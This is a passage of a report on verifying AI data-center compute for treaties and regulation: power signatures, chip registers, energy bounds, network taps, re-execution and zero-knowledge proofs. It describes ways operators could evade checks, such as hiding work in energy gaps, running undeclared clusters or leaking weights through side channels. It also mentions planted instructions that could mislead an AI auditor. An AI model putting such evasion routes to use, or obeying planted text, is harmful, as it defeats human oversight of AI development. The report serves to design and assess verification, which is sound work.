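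A classifier watching one of the generating chips could correctly label its work as inference and still miss that the chip was part of a training run. On the chips that update the weights, it would have to recognise short bursts of training between long waits. A full round can last hundreds of times longer than the slowest cycle the facility tracker looks for. Shorter cycles within each burst might be visible, but they would affect only a small part of the building's power use. For the larger Olmo reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training.

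The power pattern also depends on how the operator arranges the work. For *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) ran reinforcement learning at NVIDIA on groups of 16 to 80 chips. Generation and training took turns on the same chips in some runs, and in others ran on separate groups, either in turn or at the same time. The researchers cut the chips' energy use by up to 28%, with little loss of speed, by choosing different clock speeds for generation and training.

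Operators have an obvious reason to adopt such savings, but their readings would then differ from those a verifier had recorded earlier. A signature check might raise an alarm over an honest attempt to save electricity. Sharma and colleagues also developed a controller that adjusts clock speeds while the job runs, so even a recent recording might soon stop matching.

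## Can computation be accounted for as nuclear material is?

Computation can be accounted for only partly in the way nuclear material is. Inspectors could count chips and the hours they run, much as they count uranium cylinders, but they do not yet have a reliable way to measure how much computation a chip did in an hour. They might estimate it from the energy the chip used, but on present evidence this leaves a much wider margin for undetected diversion than a nuclear material balance does.

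Accounting is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising training from sensor readings. If checked work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a cloud customer used. Baker and colleagues use it to mean comparing total computation with declared work. They argue that computing power is easier to account for than the other inputs to AI. High-end chips are specialised and fill large buildings, whereas datasets and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has many other uses.

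### A balance for a data center

The simplest balance is in chip-hours:

Unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time

The table applies it to a hypothetical data center with 10,000 chips over 30 days.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Serving customers | 3,600,000 |
| Declared training | 2,500,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 900,000 |
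| Unexplained | 200,000 |

The verifier converts chip-hours into operations by multiplying them by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and reaches 35% of that, the unexplained hours are enough for about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would need about 7.9 million chip-hours, more than the whole data center had that month. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator's central argument in compute accounting is that too few unverified hours remain for a violation.

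### Counting the chips

Accounting for computation first requires a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location, updated whenever someone sells, moves or scraps a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy and considers it feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, which makes a register more feasible.

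Existing records of AI chips are less complete. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, knows what companies have shipped. But its records total past shipments and do not show what a site holds today, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Only data centers in a special approval program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

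Inspectors would then compare a random sample of chips with the register. By the IAEA's sampling formula, if 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, checking 46 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would also need to test whether the chips are genuine, because labels can be copied. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already left. Nuclear inspectors similarly test for dummy fuel assemblies. The equivalent test for chips is to switch one on and have it answer a random challenge using a secret key stored inside it.

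Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The burden would be small, because data centers replace failed chips anyway. In one group of 1,056 chips, about 0.45% were replaced each year, which would be about 45 chips a year in a data center with 10,000.

A cheaper check between inspections is to time a chip's reply to a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so:

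Greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves little, since the operator can add delay. A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming ordinary network speeds, but that estimate can be wrong if the operator has an unusually fast connection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track chips in transit or storage.

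The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA staff told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, in private but never in writing that tracking is feasible. NVIDIA is developing a version of the technology.

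Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the act passed in committee would accept "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. This is a good objection, since inspectors caught the altered cascades at Fordow by arriving unannounced.

### Recording what the chips did

Counting the hours each server runs is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's supply and protecting the meters with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

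Capacity is less straightforward because a chip's peak speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. NVIDIA's A100, a data center chip introduced in 2020, can perform 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion with eight-bit integers. An entry for capacity therefore means little unless it includes the number format.

Utilisation is the hardest term. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One of their solutions is to credit the operator only with the time an efficient job would have taken:

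Chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilisation)

Suppose the operator declares a run of 9 × 10^24 operations on the chips in the example. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, the run should take 5 million chip-hours. An honest operator who reached only 35% would have used 7.1 million and could not account for the extra 2.1 million. But if the verifier assumed 35% and the operator secretly reached 50%, the operator could use those 2.1 million chip-hours for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues prefer the stricter assumption, and suggest helping honest operators become more efficient. That would mean giving technical help to a possible rival, although the gains would be limited because training commonly reaches about 50% already.

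The number of operations declared can also differ from the number performed, because chips recompute some intermediate results during training. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10^25 operations for a training run, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. This difference is normal, but an operator could use the same explanation to hide other computation.

Cloud companies already keep detailed usage records for billing. Ansari considers these records usable now, but each set covers only one provider, and none covers companies that run their own chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that hardware issue a receipt for each job, so that an operator could add up a month's receipts to show what the chips had not done. That hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years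 to develop, and four more years to become widespread enough.

### Can energy close the balance?

Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the operator's control might show how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how closely such a reading could limit hidden work. They start from a simple relation:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

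Overhead includes idle circuits, leakage and cooling. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. If each operation takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the other 200 watts can power 100 trillion operations a second. If each takes 1 picojoule, the same 200 watts can power 200 trillion. The power reading is 300 watts in both cases, so a more accurate meter would not help distinguish them.

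The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. In measurements on an A100, the format alone changed it 13.5-fold and the values nearly twofold. The operator controls all of these, and the verifier cannot see them on a power meter.

Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting gap as β, the largest hidden computation that the verifier cannot rule out. It is a share of the machine's declared capacity, meaning what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

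Energy limit = h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + ΔP / (c × F)

Time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead power, F is the chip's peak speed, and g is how many times faster the chip can run in the hidden work's number format.

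The energy limit is the difference between the energy the legitimate work used and the most it might have used, since the operator can use that difference for hidden operations. The time limit applies because those operations also have to fit on the chip. An operator can hide the most on a partly occupied chip, because an idle chip has little legitimate work to hide them behind and a fully occupied one has no room for them.

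For the A100, β was at most 1.16, when declared work used 42% of capacity:

Energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 1.16

Time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The energies are in picojoules and the peak speed is in trillions of operations per second. The result can exceed one because the chip handles eight-bit numbers twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in its declared format. Unfortunately, this happens at 42% utilization, which is close to how busy chips commonly are during training.

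The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that combines the worst value of each term, so it may be higher than any real job can reach. To find out how much an operator could actually hide, Kimpson and colleagues compared two runs on an A100 that did the same declared work and used almost the same energy. One run also performed hidden operations equal to 41% of the declared capacity, and it passed the verifier's energy test. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

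The verifier can narrow the gap with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table adds one to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it under observed operating conditions | 0.34 |
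| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work therefore lowers the limit to 0.34, and reaching 0.059 requires two further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. Even 0.34 can't be achieved today, because the verifier would need to know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, and no method for establishing that is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware closely matches the operator's. With a larger mismatch, such as between chips from different manufacturers, the limit could be about 0.54.

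Kimpson and colleagues also calculated limits for hidden work in 16-bit numbers, which they consider by far the most likely format for secretly training a frontier model. The limits were 0.66 with the meter and format check, and 0.23 if the verifier could also repeat the declared work. Assuming a 16-bit format is reasonable for an A100, but developers have since trained large models with eight-bit numbers on newer chips.

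All the measurements were made on A100s, using the chip's own energy counter, not an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility, where an operator could also choose how to spread the work across machines.

### How the errors compare with nuclear ones

Nuclear material accounting can also miss losses. Miller's calculation for Rokkasho uses a multiplier of 3.29, which means a loss has to exceed about three times the measurement error before accounting can reliably detect it.

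| Balance | Gap within which diversion could escape detection |
|---|---|
| Enrichment plant, 0.2% error | 0.7% of the uranium measured |
| Reprocessing plant, 1% error | 3.3% of the plutonium measured |
| A100 energy, all four conditions | Up to 5.9% of declared capacity |
| A100 energy and format only | At least 41%, at most 116% of declared capacity |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The nuclear ones describe a chosen level of statistical confidence, while the computing ones are worst cases that assume the operator is trying to cheat. That difference favours the nuclear inspector over time, because random weighing errors partly cancel from one year to the next, but an operator can use the same gap in the energy balance every day.

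Measurement errors are also much better known for nuclear material than for computing. ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, describes an IAEA database of more than 30 years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the value the state declared. The energy figures for computing come from a handful of chips, all of the same model.

### An unobserved hour is lost

If a scale fails or a camera stops recording, inspectors can weigh the uranium again in a new inventory and may still detect a loss.

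After a gap in a data center's records, inspectors could recount the chips but not the computation, because a finished calculation leaves no stock whose size shows how much work went into it. A training run leaves weights, but the size of the file doesn't show how long the training took. In the 10,000-chip example, the chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in one unobserved week at 35% utilisation, a fifth of the European threshold.

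A compute balance therefore needs continuous records, whereas a nuclear balance can rely partly on periodic stocktaking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous on-site verification of total chip use at declared clusters. According to its notes, reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and in-person inspectors. A sealed meter could record the total energy used while inspectors were away, but that total would still have the ambiguity that Kimpson and colleagues found.

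### How Europe could check declared totals

The European Union already has a threshold but no independent way to measure computation. Developers report their own figures. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose that each developer calculate the total in two ways:

Hardware estimate = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Model estimate ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

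The six in the second formula is the sum of about two operations per weight for each token in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations.

Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training. But the developer would supply all of these figures, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them cannot detect fraudulent reporting. A developer could falsify the figures consistently, so the comparison would catch only mistakes and careless lies.

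Cloud companies could supply separate evidence of how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which would set an upper limit on the size of a run. This evidence is less useful if the developer owns the cloud company or divides the work among several providers. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the evidence voluntarily as proof of compliance.

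Undeclared runs are a separate problem because they have no reported figure to check. For these, the study suggests having cloud companies identify their largest customers, requiring chip sellers to report large sales, and mapping big clusters from public announcements and satellite images. Regulators could also test a released model and estimate from its performance how much computation went into it. That might expose an undeclared model on the market, but not one that its developer kept secret.

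### Which gaps matter for a threshold

A gap matters if a run larger than the threshold could fit in it. At peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform 8.64 × 10^23 operations a day. The table applies the A100 percentages to these chips, purely as an illustration, and shows how long hidden work would take to reach 10^25 operations.

| Hidden share of declared capacity | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
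|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 196 days | 20 days |
| 34% | 34 days | 3.4 days |
| 41% | 28 days | 2.8 days |
| 116% | 10 days | 1 day |

Even in the best case, an operator at the smaller site could hide a run that exceeds a limit of 10^25 in less than a year. Closing the balance every month would not prevent this by itself, because the operator could split the run over several months and pass each balance while the hidden total grew. For a limit of 10^26, all the times would be ten times longer, so hiding a forbidden run in a 5.9% gap at the smaller site would take more than five years.

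The amount of computing left unexplained grows with the size of the data center, as unexplained material does with the size of an enrichment plant, while the forbidden amount stays the same. An agreement that required every data center to explain 95% of its computing would therefore be strict for a small one and lax for the largest.

Errors in declared totals matter mainly near the limit. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations and the figure could be off by a factor of two, the true total could be 1.8 × 10^25, well over the European threshold. A run reported at 10^24 would still be far below the threshold with the same error. Regulators could therefore reserve their closest checks for runs declared just below the threshold and for sites so large that a whole run could be hidden within the margin of error.

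## What would a system for checking declared workloads need?

Inspectors would need a record of the data center's work that the operator cannot alter afterwards, and a way to repeat randomly chosen parts of that work to check whether the record is accurate. They would also need to know that no large job was left out of the record, which is harder to verify. Engineers have tested some of the components, but nobody has built the whole system.

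Chip counts and energy readings alone can miss a large hidden job, and sensors that detect training can miss a disguised training job. Checking individual jobs could be much more precise, because it could show which model ran, on what data, and whether the job produced the declared result.

### Snapshots inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a plan for catching large training runs that break agreed rules, and later designs build on it. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the weights. Under the plan, the chip's firmware, or built-in software, would pause at random times, about once every ten days, and copy that piece to storage. The timing would be random because an operator who could predict it could swap in other weights just before each copy.

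The firmware would also save a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The operator can therefore keep the weights secret and give the verifier only the hash. If the verifier later asks for the weights, only the original copy will match the hash. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment.

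Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to supply a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier would then rerun a few short segments of the training, starting each from one saved copy and checking that the resulting weights nearly match the next. Most later designs also use this method, called re-execution.

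For an operator with 100,000 H100 chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days, to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take some 24,000 inspections a year, because a smaller run needs far fewer chips. The figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, since a snapshot from before a run crosses the threshold can't prove that it did.

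Worldwide monitoring appears to need fewer inspectors than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch runs of 10^25 operations. At 1,000 chips a year per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors.

Shavit acknowledged that the plan depended on unsolved problems. Researchers had already fooled early versions of the transcript test. The chips also run climate models and other programs, and the firmware could not reliably identify which jobs to log. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the plan would provide assurance only about the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored.

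### Why later designs moved off the chip

The plan relies on firmware that a government could not disable or forge, and such protections have a poor record. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Software updates usually cannot fix hardware flaws, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

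Ansari argues that a chip doesn't need perfect protection and only has to show evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does. Shavit also expected inspectors to find most physical attacks, because such attacks damage the chip. Looking for damage is a reasonable defense against an operator who breaks into a chip after buying it, but it doesn't help if the manufacturer built in the weakness, since there would be no damage to find. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), cites researchers who hid a malicious change by altering the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon and leaving its layout untouched. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

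Shavit concentrated on training, but much of a developer's computing now goes into generating text, some of it for reinforcement learning. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the split between training and inference, don't provide enough information to enforce a rule like "run only approved models". The newer design aims to tie every pass through a model to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran.

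### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes dividing a data center into pods, each with a monitored link to the outside. Pods that only serve customers can be as small as a few hundred chips. For example, a customer's question might enter a pod over its link, and the answer would come back the same way.

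A network tap on the link copies everything that passes. The simplest tap is a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together. It contains no electronics, so both sides can check it under a microscope. A small processor with fixed wiring then hashes the traffic in groups of packets, treating the customer's question the same way as file transfers and maintenance traffic.

The tap sends the hashes to both the operator and the verifier, who record when each hash arrives. The tap sends no timestamps, because a compromised tap could hide data in their last digits. The operator also recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

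The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job. One entry might declare that a series of hashes corresponds to a particular model's answer to a particular request. The manifest may be false, but the operator can no longer replace the traffic to match it.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside the data center. This environment contains at least three small clusters of computers with different hardware and software. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and answer, runs the declared model on the question, and compares the new answer with the recorded one.

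Running a large model takes powerful chips, which the parties may not trust. Cankaya would give such a chip the input but not the recorded output, and have a much simpler computer compare the chip's output with the recorded one. A sabotaged chip could not fake a match because it would not have the recorded output.

The clusters then check whether the job was within the rules. A result leaves the sealed environment only if all the clusters agree, and for an innocent job it can contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated job gives a different answer, the record may be false or there may have been a technical fault, and someone has to investigate.

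Re-execution shows that a record is accurate. The verifier must also determine whether the recorded work was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a thousand answers together helped with a cyberattack takes judgement. Baker and colleagues consider fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors for this. One advantage of an AI auditor is that its owners can erase its memory afterwards. However, the text it examines could contain instructions meant to mislead it, which Cankaya lists as an open problem. The verifier can at least recheck old records when better software is available, so an operator who cheats risks being caught by future tests.

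### How many records to check

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, which keeps the work of sampling small. Cankaya also points out that an operator who wants to stay in the agreement can't risk being caught even once, whereas an open attacker can keep trying.

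As with a compute balance, however, the same percentage represents more computing at a larger site. Suppose a site has 200,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and reaching 35% of that. If every record represents the same amount of work, 1% of a year's computing is about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European Union's threshold, while 0.1% is about 2.2 × 10^24, well below it. A verifier there would therefore want to make about 3,000 checks a year rather than 300.

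The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If re-execution exposed only half of the false records it was used on, the verifier would need about 600 checks, rather than 300, for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Most importantly, sampling assumes that every job left a record. A job without one cannot be drawn in the sample, however many records the verifier checks.

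### Work that never crosses a tap

Cankaya's basic design does not tap the links between chips inside a pod, because those links carry far more traffic and delays on them slow the work. This is tolerable for a chat service, since questions and answers have to cross the monitored link. Training is harder to check, because the verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one pod or tap the fast links that carry the gradients.

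Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all communication between chips would require redesigning the hardware around them, some of which is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. Capturing random samples of the light in the fibres would reduce the load. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds involved.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" at the cluster's outer boundary. It would use taps to capture the cluster's traffic for later checking, and the two sides would not need to trust the same processor. The design is still schematic, and it would provide evidence about what ran but not determine which jobs comply with a rule.

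An operator could run a forbidden job entirely inside a pod, but would eventually want to get the results out. Under Cankaya's design, nearly all outgoing traffic has to follow from the incoming traffic and the declared work, so a file of unexplained weights would stand out. The operator might instead send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks such leaks can realistically be held below a few kilobits a second, but not stopped completely.

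Under a limit of one kilobit a second, the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years to leak out. But the same channel could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, at two bytes per token, which is enough for a secret chatbot to answer one person at a time. The limit would therefore protect well against smuggling out a finished model but poorly against small secret uses of one. Guards would also have to watch who enters the building and which machines they touch, since someone could carry out a drive.

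A memory check might expose a hidden job more directly. The verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. A quick reply shows that the data are in memory, leaving no room there for a hidden model, because ordinary memory returns data in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while even a very fast drive needs several microseconds. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives would take hours, so inspectors could not do this often. Amodo Design has run a first test of memory wiping, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

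### Getting the same answer twice

A computer can do the same calculation twice and get slightly different results, because it rounds after each step and the order of the steps can change. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up enormous quantities of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the job is divided and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

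The verifier could accept small differences between the original and repeated results, as Shavit proposed for training. Even if the operator is honest, the results of repeating a long run drift from the original, which is another reason to repeat only short segments. But an operator could smuggle data out of the building by hiding it in the tolerated differences. Disputes would also arise if the computers in the sealed environment produced different results from each other.

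Cankaya proposes that the operator record everything that affects the rounding, so that the verifier can reproduce the result exactly. Of these factors, only the number of requests in each batch keeps changing during inference, and logging it takes a single integer. Cankaya has demonstrated the method in software on Qwen3 4B, but that model has four billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

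The remaining worry is that emulating an AI chip in software is slow. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation, and thought it practical only on a very small scale. If the verifier sampled one request in a million and repeated it this way, that would add only 1% to the data center's computing. The answer might still arrive very late, though, and repeating a long training segment would be much more of a burden than repeating a single chat reply.

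### Reinforcement learning and non-AI jobs

Shavit suggested that operators commit to the training data before a run starts, to stop them from inventing a transcript afterwards. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea.

Taps avoid that problem because they commit the operator to the traffic after the model has produced it. A verifier could in principle check that a given version of the model wrote an attempt, that the grading program gave it the declared score, and that the next update used both. The verifier would need the exact weights that produced each sampled attempt. Keeping 1,000 versions of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 810 terabytes, which a large data center could store. If the model had searched the web or used another outside tool, the operator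 would also have to save the replies.

This works only if the reinforcement learning attempts cross a monitored link. When the same pod generates the attempts and updates the weights, the whole loop can run without sending anything over that link. Neither Shavit nor Cankaya reports a test on reinforcement learning, so it remains the largest untested case for both re-execution and sensors.

Jobs unrelated to AI are a smaller problem. For cryptocurrency mining, an inspector can quickly confirm the answer without repeating the work. For other jobs, Baker and colleagues suggest also asking whether the declaration is plausible. For example, an AI company that reported spending $1 billion on weather simulations would need to explain why.

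### A neutral data center or a mathematical proof

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hardware in the operator's data centers produce commitments to the data and code in use. The operator would then reveal the data inside a separate, neutral data center that the parties had built and secured together, and neither party could take the data out. Cankaya, by contrast, would not let confidential data leave the operator's premises, even in encrypted form. Using a neutral site means fewer places to guard, but states would have to agree on how to move their most valuable files there.

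The commitments could come from confidential computing or from new networking hardware. Confidential computing protects data during processing and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The networking hardware would commit the operator to all traffic, much like Cankaya's taps. Confidential computing could spread sooner because leading chips already have it, but the security failures that Baker and colleagues describe make it a doubtful basis for checking a hostile state. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that if one has a flaw, the other still works.

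A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed environment. It lets the operator prove mathematically that a committed model produced a committed answer, without revealing the model. The verifier checks the proof and never handles the operator's data.

The drawback is that making a proof takes far more computing than the work being checked. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. The pass itself takes well under a second. Here too, the verifier can reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs of only a sample of requests. In Cankaya's example of a site with 200,000 chips, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests were false.

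For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips if the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as slowly as it did in the zkLLM tests, which is a long extrapolation. The proofs work with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of real AI chips, and standard versions reveal the model's architecture. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a fallback until they improve. A system that used them would still need taps or something similar, because a proof about one request doesn't show that there were no others.

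### Layers, and the sites nobody declared

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and would not rely on any one of them alone: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. The gain is smaller if the layers share a weakness, such as network taps and power meters that depend on the same trusted computers for analysis.

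An operator can also cheat in whatever way the layers are worst at detecting. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors catch 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters. A sensible cheater would build a hidden cluster, and the excellent re-execution system at the declared site would never check the workloads run there.

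Taps and re-execution cannot check chips in an undeclared building. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because many small sites can now train one model together. Such tracking would miss chips sold before it began. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips or servers that would block forbidden jobs wherever they were, but these would need reliable protection against tampering, which is a major unsolved problem.

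People may be the best source of information on hidden sites. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and anyone on a team that large might reveal a hidden site. But a government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and Baker and colleagues note that automation could reduce the staff it needs.

| Approach | Readiness | Main cost | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What it can miss |
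|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions exist, strong ones do not | Possibly replacing millions of chips | The chips' designers and manufacturers | Older chips, built-in weaknesses |
| Taps and sealed re-execution | Many parts exist, but not the whole system | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | Its own computers and the guards | Work that stays inside a pod |
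| Neutral data center | Needs years of work | A new site and hardware in every data center | A site built jointly with a rival | Work without a commitment |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated on models with 13 billion weights | 0.05% of chips in the example at that size | The mathematics, and the taps | Unrecorded work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soonest | Relatively low | Staff who are willing to talk | Projects with few, loyal staff |

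### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could do so with a full system after five years of serious effort. The full system would take longer because the devices are useful only with secure buildings, trusted computers to check the records and a tested way of repeating the work.

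Other estimates fall in between. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. These plans also depend on a small number of companies making advanced chips. Ansari expects that concentration to decline, which would make the plans harder to carry out later.

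Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. Companies have already used network taps. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But the cost figure is only a target, and Cankaya acknowledges that nobody has established what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center. If the traffic far exceeds what customers' questions and answers would require, the taps and storage will cost more. Engineers also have yet to build a hard-wired version of the device that removes hidden messages from network traffic.

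Research funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure processors of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

The closest thing to a pilot is a project in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety tests on a model without exposing secrets. The participants were cooperating, and they tested the model's behaviour, not whether a data center had hidden any work. In a trial of the harder problem of detecting hidden work, one team would try to run an undeclared job on a working cluster without being caught by another team's taps. Cankaya calls for this kind of test as soon as there is a prototype.

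## How quickly could a civilian AI cluster be turned to forbidden training?

A cluster of 100,000 modern chips could reach the revoked American order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. If the operator diverted only 5% of the chips and left the rest serving customers, reaching the threshold would take nearly eight months. One of the largest sites operating in 2026 could in principle reach it in a day and a half.

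These figures come from a formula modelled on the one for enrichment, which divides the separative work still needed by the work the centrifuges can do:

Breakout time = FLOPs still needed / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

AI has no established measure of breakout time, so this formula and the comparisons with enrichment below are illustrations, not published findings.

### Working through the sum

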